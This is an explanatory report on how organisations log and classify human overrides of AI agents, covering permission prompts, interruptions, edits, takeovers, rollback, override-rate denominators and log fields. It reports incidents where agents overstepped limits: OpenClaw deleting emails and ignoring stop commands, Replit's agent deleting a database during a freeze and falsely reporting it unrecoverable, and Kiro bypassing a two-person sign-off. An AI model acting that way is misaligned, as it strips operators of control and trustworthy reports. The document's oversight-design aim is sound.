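# Recording and classifying human overrides of autonomous AI agents

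## What it means to override an AI agent, and why records are kept

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, changing files or sending messages, with some independence from the person it works for. The person supervising the agent, called the operator, can usually intervene. An override is any human act that prevents, stops, changes, replaces or reverses an action by the agent. Organisations that run agents log many of these acts, and some also sort the entries by reason. They use the records to establish who did what, to improve the agent, and to decide how far it may work unsupervised.

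Much of the direct evidence concerns programming. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions sampled from outside customers. Programmers can test an agent's work by running it, but in medicine or finance, checking takes more effort, and people may supervise agents differently.

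### Agents, tool calls, turns and permission prompts

A language model on its own only produces text. Someone who asks a chat assistant how to restart a server gets instructions and has to carry them out. In an agent, a program around the model, called the harness, executes certain outputs. When the model outputs a request to run a command, the harness runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. Each such action is a tool call. The request alone changes nothing, as Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of the power to halt running machines. Whoever controls the harness's passwords and permissions can therefore halt an agent regardless of what the model writes.

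A turn, as Anthropic's usage study counts it, is the stretch of agent work from a user message until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works* defines a turn more narrowly, as one round of tool calls and results. In the guide's example, an agent told to fix failing tests runs them, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports success. That is four turns by the guide's count and one by the study's, so rates per turn from two logs are comparable only if both logs count turns the same way.

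A permission prompt is the harness's request that the operator allow or deny a tool call before it runs. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompts appear before file edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Operators can also write rules that allow certain commands in advance. Since August 2026, new sessions on several paid plans have started in auto mode by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that in this mode an automated classifier checks each tool call and blocks the risky ones. No person acts when the classifier blocks a call, so the block is not an override.

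### Five forms of override

An invented example shows how one disagreement can take five forms. An agent that manages a company's servers finds that a database is responding slowly and starts to restart it at 14:05. The engineer on call stops the restart because a customer's data is being migrated into that database. The engineer and the customer had agreed on the migration time by phone that morning, and the agent has no access to the call.

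If a permission prompt had appeared at 14:04, the engineer could have refused the restart and the migration would have continued uninterrupted. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists a preview of the whole plan among the practical means of oversight, which would allow a refusal even earlier. But refusing a tool call blocks only that call, and the agent still has the same goal. After a denial, Anthropic's harness sends the model a rejection message in place of a result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. If the agent could not restart the invented database, it might next end the longest-running queries, which could include the migration.

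An interruption, the form of override in the story as first told, happens while the agent is working. In Claude Code, a user can press the escape key, which cancels the running tool call at once, or type a correction, which waits until the running calls have finished, by which time the database may be down. Not every interruption countermands an instruction. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) distinguished messages that add a requirement, correct a mistaken one or withdraw one, and sent them to web-browsing agents 60% of the way through a task. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, completed about 55% of the tasks with an added requirement within thirty further actions. The model is a year old. The comparison runs also never received the full request, so the figure mixes the difficulty of the tasks with the difficulty of changing course. The result is still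 a reason to log what the agent did after an interruption.

Editing lets the action go ahead in altered form. LangChain, which publishes software for building agents, lets a person approve a tool call, edit it, reject it or answer it directly. Its example of an edit is changing the recipient before an email is sent. The engineer in the invented example might change the restart time from now to 22:00. An edit is easy to lose from the record. LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes a marker on the message that follows a rejection, but describes no marker on tool output that follows an edit. Someone who reads only that output would think the agent itself had planned the 22:00 restart.

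In a takeover, the operator performs steps in the agent's place, sometimes without sending any message. The engineer might pause the agent, shut down a reporting job that is slowing the database, and then either hand control back or finish the work alone. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 web tasks that 20 people carried out with an agent. They treated each unbroken run of human steps as one event and checked whether the agent acted again afterwards. Some participants stepped in late and kept control, while others made a short correction and handed it back.

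Undoing comes last, and it often cannot fully reverse what the agent did. Claude Code saves copies of files before editing them so that an operator can restore them. The copies do not cover databases or other remote systems, and Anthropic warns that they also miss files changed by shell commands. The engineer cannot undo a database restart, but can repair its effects by bringing the database back up, checking the customer's data and resuming the migration from its last saved point.

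Operators often begin an undo with pushback, a message after the agent's turn that corrects the work, rejects it or reports that it failed. Researchers define pushback differently. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, counts supplying missing information as a correction, while *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) excludes messages that add information the agent could not have had. If the invented engineer wrote afterwards only to mention the phone agreement, the message would count as pushback under the *SWE-chat* definition but not under the *SWE-WhatIf* one.

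The five forms sort overrides by their timing and by what the operator does. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts interventions by mental effort, meaning how much planning and anticipation they demand. The scale has six levels:

1. pausing a process, or rejecting a decision, until circumstances change;
2. taking detailed control, or modifying the single decision;
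3. changing data, thresholds or rules for the present case;
4. making such changes as an experiment, to see what follows;
5. making them for a future period or type of case;
6. intervening in several connected processes and watching for side effects.

Each level has one version for continuous control, as in a self-parking car, and another for case-by-case decisions, as in a warehouse ordering system. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan actions and did not test them on users. The effort an intervention takes is also a poor measure of its importance. Stopping the invented restart until the migration ends is at level 1, however much customer data depends on it. The scale covers only temporary interventions that leave the system ready to resume. It therefore excludes emergency shutdowns and permanent changes of settings, though both can be overrides in the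 wider sense used here.

Every form of override depends on what people who work on agent safety call interruptibility. As a principle for managing agents, it means that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. It also makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects.

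### Rejecting a recommendation and countermanding an action

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) puts a grammar checker near the bottom of its scale of autonomy because the checker changes nothing unless the user approves. A warehouse robot that runs continuously, but that supervisors can override, ranks higher. If the person does nothing, the checker leaves the text alone, whereas the robot keeps working. If the invented agent had only recommended a restart, the engineer could have rejected the advice by ignoring it, but ignoring the agent at 14:05 means that the database goes down.

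Operators can be wrong about which arrangement they have. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI researcher at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete or archive, according to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*. The agent began deleting them. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue wrote that she had told it to confirm before acting, could not stop it from her phone, and had to run to the computer running it. She stopped the deletions by killing every process on that machine, according to her message to the agent, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Because this kind of override happens outside the harness, the agent's own log may show only that the entries stop.

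When an action goes ahead unless someone stops it, the operator may have very little time to intervene. In Anthropic's study, the median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds, although the longest one in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that emergency switches and rollbacks will work well on agents that act faster than people can follow. An operator with only seconds to act presses stop first and records the reason later, if at all. A reviewer needs separate times for the start of the action, the stop command and the actual halt, because a single timestamp doesn't show whether the command came in time or seconds too late.

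Stopping an action halfway also has effects. The invented restart may already have closed the customer's connections when the engineer intervenes, and a half-stopped database could be worse for the migration than a completed restart. Perez describes the same problem in chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators must shut the plant down in sequence. An entry that reads only "interrupted" leaves out which steps had finished and what state they left the system in.

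Anthropic used a Claude model to estimate that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its customer sample were irreversible. The model assessed individual calls with little information about the surrounding systems, but whether a call can be reversed often depends on those systems. For example, restarting a database does little harm when it is idle but can permanently destroy work during a migration.

Some actions are never reviewed by a person. Even before the classifier became the default, experienced Claude Code users auto-approved all actions in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. People may also approve a prompt without paying attention to it. When Anthropic included one plainly dangerous command in the prompts shown to 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% refused it. Anthropic used this result to argue for its classifier, and the testers had less to lose than real operators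 because they were not working on their own projects. Still, a logged approval shows only that someone clicked, and an action with no override may not have been seen by anyone.

Harm can also occur with no override to record. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported AI incidents and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. The incidents extend well beyond agents and include deepfakes and fraud, so this share is weak evidence about agents in particular.

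### What each use of a record requires

For accountability, the essential facts are who intervened, with what authority, what the agent had proposed, what ran and what followed. The identity of the person who intervened needs checking. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A log that copied the display name would have wrongly attributed the order to the owner. In the invented case, a reviewer would want proof that the person who stopped the restart was the engineer on call, and a record of the database's state before and after.

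None of that tells a developer how to improve the agent. For that, the record must explain what was missing or mistaken and what the operator wanted instead. Guo and colleagues found that participants stepped in to correct errors, to enforce preferences they had not fully spelled out, and to get past menus and other page elements that the agent handled badly. These causes need different fixes. The agent in the invented example may have judged the slow database correctly given the information it had. If the operator logs only "wrong action", developers may make the agent reluctant to restart databases in general. Recording the phone agreement would let them give the agent a calendar of planned migrations instead. Herrmann adds that one odd case needs no change to the system, but a repeated intervention suggests that someone should change a setting permanently. Developers need comparable log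 entries to spot that repetition.

Deciding how much independence to give an agent requires information about the actions that nobody overrode. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes five levels of permitted autonomy. At the third, an agent's actions must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some way of limiting the damage. At the fourth, people handle exceptions and no longer oversee individual steps. Before moving the invented agent up a level, its owner would want to know how many restarts it had carried out, how many of them a person could have stopped, and how much damage a bad one would have done. The total number of restarts matters because three overrides are a much larger share of five restarts than of five thousand.

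Giving an agent more independence also leaves fewer overrides to record later. At the highest level of autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the user has only activity logs and an emergency off switch, so refusals and edits can no longer occur. The number of overrides also depends on who supervises. Guo and colleagues sorted their 20 participants into four styles, from people who rarely intervened to people who did so constantly, and half of the tasks were the same for everyone. If a more hands-off engineer supervised the invented agent, its override count would probably fall even though the agent had not changed.

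## Deciding which events count as overrides

Studies of coding agents differ in which events they count as overrides and in what total they divide by to get a rate. In one collection of sessions, users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in nearly half. A company could report either figure as its override rate.

### Interruptions and automatic approval

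Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code measures interruptions as a share of turns. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. By their 750th session, users also approved every action automatically about twice as often as newcomers. Experienced users therefore checked fewer actions in advance but stopped the agent more often.

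Anthropic's main explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. A new user reads each permission prompt and refuses whatever looks wrong, which leaves little to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may set harder tasks, and that Claude Code at the time asked for approval by default, which steered new users towards refusing. That default has since changed on several paid plans, so the gap between new and experienced users may be different now. Selection could also contribute, since people who reach 750 sessions have chosen to keep using the agent.

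When a preset rule allows a command, no permission prompt appears, so the operator has no chance to refuse it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's event log records whether each permission decision was "accept" or "reject" and whether it came from a user or from a source such as the configuration. A logged acceptance may therefore not have come from a person. If a rule in the invented example allowed all restarts, the log would show an accepted restart at 14:05, although the engineer would have refused it. The engineer's objection could still be recorded as an interruption, pushback or repair work, but only after the restart had begun.

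A drop in refusals can mean that the agent proposes better actions or that it asks about fewer of them. Refusals may also drop when tasks get harder. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls from outside customers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked a person as involved when none was.

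Anthropic's internal count of "human interventions" probably includes more than interruptions. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The study does not define an intervention, but separate research by Anthropic found that a typical Claude Code session has only about four turns. If users interrupt 9% of turns, a typical session has fewer than 0.4 interruptions, and reaching 3.3 would take about 37 turns. The internal count may also include permission decisions or corrective messages, so its fall does not contradict the rise in interruptions among outside users.

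Sessions are also an unstable denominator. If staff began opening a new session for each small task, interventions per session would fall even if staff intervened just as often.

### Pushback in SWE-chat

*SWE-chat*, the Stanford collection of coding sessions, lets researchers compare different events within the same sessions. Its September 2026 release covers 707 public code repositories and 589 users, and has more than three times the almost 6,000 sessions in the first release in April. The developers had all installed a logging tool made by the company Entire and published their logs. As early adopters working in the open, they may have different habits from staff working on private company code. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository.

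The researchers calculated the rates below from only the Claude Code sessions, so that they could compare their results with Anthropic's. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%. The researchers looked for pushback only in messages that were not interruptions, so the two categories don't overlap, and users did one or the other in 50.2% of turns.

The interruption rate is close to Anthropic's figure for new users, despite the very different sample. Interruptions are easy to count consistently because the harness writes a notice into the transcript each time. The researchers used a language model to infer pushback from the conversation, and it makes some mistakes. Their definition of pushback is also broad. It includes a user writing "actually, let's do X instead", even if the agent did exactly what the user had first asked. The 45.7% therefore measures how often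 users redirected the agent, and the agent's error rate could be much lower.

The April release put pushback at 39% of turns. The later increase is more likely to come from a change in the sample or the labelling than from growing dissatisfaction, because the rate within the September data stayed fairly steady from January to September. Pushback also varies with the kind of work. When the researchers grouped prompts by topic, it reached 74% in work on user interfaces. A team that moved its agent from documentation to interface design might see its override rate jump even if the agent had not become worse.

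A single figure for interruptions combines different kinds of events. In *SWE-chat*, 14.7% of interrupted turns broke off just after the agent called the tool that presents a finished plan for approval, although that tool accounts for only 0.1% of all tool calls. These users were in effect rejecting a plan before the agent had changed any code, so a log that sorts overrides by how much the agent had already done should separate them from interruptions in the middle of an edit. Other interruptions may not be overrides, since some users in Anthropic's sample stopped the agent because they already had what they needed.

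Some logs don't contain enough detail to make any of these distinctions. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of Claude Code activity at companies that use Jellyfish's software, acknowledges that its data cannot distinguish a person interrupting a run from one adding context. It also measures turns in whole minutes, with each turn starting at the first minute of agent activity after a minute of human activity. Most turns in Anthropic's study were shorter than a minute, so this method could merge several of them into one. Any rate per turn would then be higher than Anthropic's, even for identical behaviour.

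### Silent overrides

People also override agents without telling them. A programmer may let the agent finish, then delete half of its code before committing the result (saving it to the project's permanent history). Neither the permission log nor the conversation shows any disagreement.

To find these deletions, *SWE-chat* replayed every file change the agent had made, in order, and tagged each line as the agent's or as already present. It then compared the result with the committed version. In the September release, people had deleted 29.8% of the lines that agents wrote, down from 42.2% in the April release. The mix of projects and agents also changed, so it is hard to say how much of the drop reflects better code.

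The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand to see whether the code survived elsewhere in the commit. In 92 of them it did not reappear in any form, and in the other eight it came back with changes or something resembling it remained. Most deletions were therefore real removals. It is less clear whether they were disagreements, because a programmer may also delete test scaffolding or an experiment that has served its purpose.

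The measure misses other silent overrides. When users throw away everything the agent produced, they often commit nothing, so the session never enters the collection. The line counts also cover only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match unambiguously to a commit. If a user tells the agent to rewrite its own code, the replaced lines count as the agent's revisions, even though the user requested them.

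Lines are an odd unit for counting decisions, because deleting a 500-line file is one decision, while removing single lines in ten places may be ten. The survival rate also depends on the denominator. In the April data, 44.3% of all the lines agents wrote survived into commits, or 50.3% if the lines that agents replaced themselves are excluded from the total.

Outside programming, there may be no commit to compare with. Suppose an agent raises a database's connection limit on Monday, and an engineer quietly lowers it again on Thursday. An organisation would find this override only by comparing the server's settings over time and checking who changed them. Otherwise, the agent's change would appear to have been accepted.

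### Stops that the agent initiates

An agent that pauses to ask a question has not been overridden, but its questions affect the number of overrides. If the agent in the invented example had asked at 14:04 whether it could restart the database, the engineer could have said "no" and would not have needed to interrupt it. Whether that answer counts as an override depends on what the agent proposed. A "no" to a specific restart prevents an action, just as a refusal at a permission prompt does, but choosing between two options the agent offered is not an override.

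The two main sources disagree on whether agents stop to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt them. Anthropic found that Claude Code did, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In Stanford's *SWE-chat*, the agent stopped to ask in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5%. *SWE-chat* calls the difference surprising but does not explain it.

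The most likely reason is that *SWE-chat* and Anthropic counted different things. *SWE-chat* illustrates an agent stop with a built-in tool that asks the user a multiple-choice question. If its count includes only calls to that tool, it misses every question the agent wrote as ordinary text at the end of a turn. Anthropic had a Claude model read the sessions and group the agent's reasons for stopping, which would pick up questions in any form and perhaps some endings that were not requests for help. The kind of work could also contribute, since agents in *SWE-chat* asked questions in 6.8% of turns that called for writing code, compared with 2.7% of turns spent explaining or testing it. The samples also differ in date and users, so it would be premature to conclude that agents have become less willing to ask.

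The word "interruption" can also mislead. In the coding tool Cursor, a classifier reviews some of the agent's actions, and an interruption means that the tool stops to involve the user. Cursor reports that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats contain at least one interruption. Neither figure is an override rate, because the tool is interrupting the user.

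### Measuring takeovers

When a person performs some of the steps, a count of interventions doesn't show how much the person did or whether the agent ever resumed. Guo and colleagues designed four measures to capture both for CowCorpus, their dataset of 400 web tasks by 20 people.

For one participant, across all of that person's tasks, let A be the number of steps by the agent and H the number by the human. E is the number of interventions, each an unbroken run of human steps, and B is the number of interventions after which the agent acted again. The measures are:

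- Frequency = E ÷ (A + H), the number of interventions per step.
- Intensity = H ÷ A, the number of human steps for each agent step.
- Position = (1 ÷ H) × Σ(t ÷ T), where t is the place of a human step in its task, T is the length of that task, and the sum runs over all human steps. A value near 1 means that the person acted late.
- Handback rate = B ÷ E, the share of interventions after which the agent resumed.

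Suppose the agent spends six steps investigating the slow database, the engineer takes two steps to shut down a reporting job, and the agent finishes with two more. Frequency is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1, and intensity is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. The human steps came seventh and eighth out of ten, so position is 0.75, and the handback rate is 1. If the agent had instead taken the first eight steps and the engineer the last two, frequency and intensity would be the same, but position would rise to 0.95 and the handback rate would fall to 0. Only position and handback rate distinguish a brief correction from a person finishing the job alone.

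The formulas count an intervention only when the person takes a step in the task, and this gap matters for infrastructure work. An engineer who stops the 14:05 restart and does nothing else would score zero on frequency, although that stop is the most important override in the story. Position and handback rate are also undefined for someone who never takes a step, because both formulas then divide by zero.

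The measures are more reliable than the dataset's totals. The intensity formula divides by agent steps, but a table caption in the same work describes intensity as the percentage of all actions that were human. For the ten-step task above, that would be 20% instead of 25%. The introduction reports 1,476 human steps, while the reported averages per task imply about 500. Participants could attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the dataset may omit failed attempts, where takeovers may be most common. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older model, and people would probably need to help a current agent less.

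### One log, several rates

An invented log shows how far apart the rates can be. In one month, the infrastructure agent runs 50 sessions containing 200 turns and 2,000 tool calls. Of those calls, 400 wait for a permission prompt and the rest run under preset rules. The engineers refuse 20 calls, interrupt 12 turns and reverse 8 of the 100 changes the agent makes to running servers. These 40 overrides occur in 15 sessions.

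| Event counted | Divided by | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | All tool calls | 20 ÷ 2,000 | 1% |
| Refusals | Permission prompts | 20 ÷ 400 | 5% |
| Interruptions | Turns | 12 ÷ 200 | 6% |
| Reversals | Changes to running servers | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% |
| All overrides | All tool calls | 40 ÷ 2,000 | 2% |
| All overrides | Sessions | 40 ÷ 50 | 0.8 per session |
| Sessions with any override | Sessions | 15 ÷ 50 | 30% |

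Both figures are accurate, so a vendor could advertise the 1% while a critic quotes the 30%. Dividing by tool calls produces a low rate because most calls are routine steps, such as reading a file, that hardly anyone would want to stop. It also gives long tasks more weight. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its own sample of tool calls, where a single programming job may contribute dozens of file edits.

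Suppose the owner now adds rules that approve most actions automatically. The next month again has 200 turns and 2,000 tool calls, but only 40 permission prompts. The engineers refuse 2 calls, interrupt 22 turns and reverse 16 changes. Refusals have fallen from 1% of tool calls to 0.1%, but this doesn't show that the agent has improved, because the engineers still refuse 5% of prompts and still make 40 overrides in total. Twice as many of those overrides now come after the agent has already altered a server.

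The log also needs a rule for overrides that come from the same disagreement. The engineer might refuse the 14:05 restart, interrupt the agent when it starts ending long-running queries instead, and then restore a query it had already ended. Those are three overrides but one disagreement, about whether anything should disturb the database during the migration. If the 40 overrides in the first month came from 25 disagreements, the rate per session would be 0.5 instead of 0.8. An agent that persists after a refusal will look worse when overrides are counted than when disagreements are. Keeping every event and adding a shared identifier for the disagreement makes sense, because a reviewer can merge separate entries later but cannot split a merged one.

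### Choosing the event and the denominator

A workable rule is to count the events that could change the decision at hand and divide by the number of occasions when such an event could have happened. A refusal can happen only at a permission prompt, an interruption only while the agent is working, and a reversal only after a change that someone can undo. People can push back only on earlier work, so the opening message of a session does not belong in the denominator for pushback. Whoever publishes the rate should also give both counts and the number of agent actions that fell outside the denominator.

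For accountability, a complete list matters more than a rate. An investigator looking into the lost migration wants a record of every refusal, stop and repair around 14:05, and learns little from knowing that overrides were rare that month.

Developers who want to improve the agent should count disagreements, including pushback and silent changes, and divide by the number of tasks of the same kind. Otherwise, a shift from documentation to interface work could look like a decline in quality. A manager planning staff time would do better to measure overrides per hour of supervision, because the rate per turn can be the same whether three engineers watch one agent or one engineer watches three, even though the staff time is very different.

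The choice of denominator is riskiest when an organisation is deciding whether to let an agent act alone. The override rate should then cover a single type of action and include only the actions that a person reviewed. Suppose an agent proposed 60 restarts over a year, and an engineer reviewed 20 of them and overrode 3. The override rate is 3 out of 20, or 15%. Dividing by all 60 gives 5%, but that treats the 40 unreviewed restarts as correct.

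## What each log entry should contain

Each log entry should record whether a person saw the restart, who rejected it, if anyone did, and whether the restart stopped. An entry that reads only "restart, rejected" omits all three, and an organisation needs the first to calculate how often engineers override the restarts they review. Current products record the decision fairly well, but they record much less about the reason for it, and some sessions export nothing.

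### The proposed action and the rule in force

An entry should start with the exact tool call the agent proposed, including its inputs. "Restart the database" could mean waiting for running queries to finish or cutting them off, and a reviewer can't judge a refusal without knowing which. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, Claude Code's event for permission decisions, "tool_decision", includes the tool's name but by default not the command. A refused restart and a refused request to list some files would both appear as rejected calls to Bash, the tool for shell commands. Administrators can add the full command by turning on detailed logging.

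If the operator edits the call, the entry needs both the original and the edited version. A newer LangChain mode, which pauses separately for each call, adds a note to the result of an edited call to inform the model of the change, although developers can switch the note off. A reviewer would still need the original inputs to see what the person objected to.

The entry also needs to identify the task, because steps that are each acceptable can together cause harm. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, notes that a record could show forty-seven approvals without showing where they were leading. Claude Code gives the same identifier to every event that follows a user's message, so a reviewer can at least reconstruct the sequence.

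Recording the agent and model versions lets a reviewer check whether new software changed the override rate. New versions sometimes label events differently. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code sometimes logged a permission prompt that had failed for technical reasons as "user_reject", and it now logs the failure as "config". Recorded refusals could therefore fall after the update even if people behaved as before. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, attaches the program version, the model and the approval settings to its events, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Claude Code's decision event doesn't list the model, so a reviewer has to look it up in neighbouring events.

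The rule in force shows whether a person had any chance to object. In Claude Code, the source "config" can mean a project setting, a personal rule, company policy, the permission mode, an approval from earlier in the session or a tool that the software treats as safe. The event doesn't indicate which applied. After a bad restart, the organisation would know that some setting had allowed it but not which one to change. Codex rules can include an explanation. Each sample rule in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) has a "justification" line, such as one for letting the agent inspect servers for debugging. If the log entry identified the rule, a reviewer could find the reason for an automatic decision in that line.

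If a log entry omits the agent's approval requirements and scope of action, reviewers can rarely reconstruct them later. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents but could sort the agents only into low and high autonomy, because the reports rarely documented either setting consistently enough for finer categories.

### What the operator saw, who decided and when

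Whether an operator made a reasonable decision depends on what was on the screen. LangChain lets developers write a description for each approval request, and that text would be simple to store with the answer. Claude Code's decision event has no field for the text of the prompt. In the invented example, the engineer might have seen a line announcing the restart but no list of running queries. A reviewer who later opened the full query list could easily overestimate how much the engineer knew.

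When users sign in with a Claude account, Claude Code adds their email address and account number to every event. If the organisation connects with an API key (a password for programs) or through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, the events identify only the session and the installation, so administrators have to add the user's identity themselves.

Even a label that mentions a user may not mean that a person acted. In interactive Claude Code sessions, "user_reject" means someone chose "No" at a prompt. In non-interactive sessions, such as those started by a script, it can also mean that a call matched a deny rule in the user's personal settings. An organisation that combines the two kinds of session will count some automatic blocks as human refusals.

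The entry should give the operator's role at the time and the source for it, such as the on-call rota, because a name alone doesn't show that the person had the authority to decide. The draft standard in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) would require a register of the people who may decide about each object the agent can change. If the first person didn't respond, the system would contact the next one on the list.

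Besides the times of the action, the stop command and the halt, the entry should record when the request appeared on the operator's screen. The gap between request and answer shows whether the operator had time to read the request. Sato illustrates this with a hypothetical purchasing agent that sends 47 confirmation requests in 90 minutes. By the fortieth approval, the buyer's response time has fallen from 45 seconds to under 3, so the system blocks further approvals for half an hour. A quick answer is not always careless, since an engineer who already knew about a migration could refuse a restart in a second. Claude Code's tracing feature, still in beta, measures the wait for a permission decision separately from the tool's running time.

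### The decision and the reason

The products differ in how finely they divide decisions, and only LangChain has a place for a person's reason.

| | Claude Code and Cowork | Codex | LangChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible decisions | Accept, reject | Approved, denied, aborted | Approve, edit, reject, respond |
| Source of the decision | Six values, including "hook", "user_reject" and "user_abort" | Configuration or user | The reviewer's answer, with no identity in the documented examples |
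| Field for a person's reason | None | None | Optional message with a rejection |

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. The Codex column combines OpenAI's documentation with an independent guide, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), which adds the "aborted" value.

Some of these values are easy to misread. Claude Code uses "user_abort" when someone dismisses a prompt without answering, and treats it as a rejection. The person may have objected to the action or only wanted to type something first. LangChain's "respond" option is for answering the agent's questions, and the agent receives the answer as a successful tool result. If the engineer in the example used it to refuse the restart, the agent might conclude that the restart had worked, and the log would also show a success. Requests that nobody answers need their own value too, because nobody has refused them.

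LangChain's message field comes closest to recording the reason for an override, but it is meant for feedback to the agent. The example in the code reference, "Action not allowed", wouldn't help a later reviewer understand the decision. An engineer might write "wait until 17:00", which is a useful instruction but leaves out the migration that is the reason for waiting. It would be better to have separate fields for the instruction and the reason, and to record the reason as both a fixed code and the operator's own words.

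Automatic decisions often come with better explanations than human ones. Codex can send approval requests to a second agent instead of a person, and according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this agent returns a rationale with its decision. Claude Code users can install a hook, a script that checks tool calls before they run and can give Claude the reason when it blocks one. An operator who clicks "No" can explain the refusal in the next message to the agent, but Claude Code's export removes message text by default.

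### Sessions that leave no entry

An empty log can mean that nobody overrode the agent or that the session never sent its events. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex exports no events until someone turns the feature on. Even then, events can't leave a machine where Codex has no network access. The independent guide reports that version 0.125.0, current in April 2026, also sent nothing when another program ran Codex as a tool through MCP. Later versions may have fixed this. The guide is not fully reliable, since it wrongly states that Claude Code has no audit of tool decisions.

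Claude Code also needs configuring before it exports events, and settings on employees' computers don't apply to cloud sessions. A code repository's settings can switch the export off unless an administrator has locked it. Codex ignores telemetry settings in project files, so a repository can't switch off its export that way. In Cowork, turning on the export doesn't affect sessions that are already open. If the company's network rules block the receiving server, Cowork drops the events without warning.

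Interruptions are missing even from sessions that export correctly. Claude Code's documentation lists no event for stopping a running tool call, although the local transcript contains a notice of the interruption. In the invented example, if a preset rule had allowed the restart, an analyst counting rejections in the export would miss the engineer's stop.

Organisations can find missing sessions by comparing the log with an independent count, such as the number of agent processes started on each server. They should also keep every one of these events rather than sampling them to save storage. The Codex guide suggests keeping 10% of routine telemetry but every tool decision, because decisions take up little space and matter most in an audit.

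### Attempted and effective stops

Each entry should record both the stop command and any evidence that the action ended, because a command can fail. Huang recounts that in the OpenClaw case, Summer Yue sent several stop commands before she ended the process. A log of only successful stops would show one override and a control that worked, while a log of only the commands would show several overrides and could suggest that the agent had obeyed the first. With both, a reviewer could see that every message failed and count the emails the agent deleted between the first command and the halt.

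Breaches of standing instructions need their own type of entry, because an operator who has forbidden an action in advance may get no chance to stop it. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on all changes. Wang and colleagues note that the founder learned of this only after the deletion was complete. A log that recorded only overrides would omit the incident. According to Huang, the agent also invented about four thousand user records and falsely told the founder that the data was unrecoverable. Evidence that a stop worked should therefore come from the affected system, not from the agent's report.

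Each log entry must state which approvals were required as well as which decisions people made, because an agent can bypass an approval step without anyone rejecting anything. Amazon's Kiro agent, which had inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must sign off on production changes. Wang and colleagues report that it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. A list of people's decisions would not reveal the problem, but a reviewer who could also see the required approvals would notice that two were missing.

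Wang and colleagues settled on separate categories for cases where nobody intervened in time and cases where an intervention or handover failed, because users had different options in each. The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. Earlier warnings would help an operator who found out too late, but they would not have helped Yue, whose stop commands failed.

Ordinary software behaviour can also cancel a rejection. In LangChain, a developer can write a condition that determines which tool calls need review. The software checks the condition again after the reviewer answers, and LangChain warns that if the call no longer needs review, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected it. For example, if database restarts need review only before 18:00 and an agent requests one at 17:59, the database will restart even if an engineer rejects the request at 18:01. A log that stored only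 the engineer's answer would wrongly imply that the restart was blocked.

One field for the attempt and another for its effect would cover all these cases. The effect could take one of six values:

- prevented: the action never began;
- halted partway, with a list of the steps that had finished;
- too late: the action finished before the stop arrived;
- ignored: the action continued after the stop;
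- circumvented: the agent pursued the same result through another call;
- unknown.

If each log entry records whether the override halted the action in time, an organisation can calculate how often its controls work. For example, if engineers try to stop an agent 12 times in a month and halt the action in time on 9 of those attempts, the stop control is 75% effective. The three failures would not show up in a count of attempts alone.

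### What laws and draft standards require

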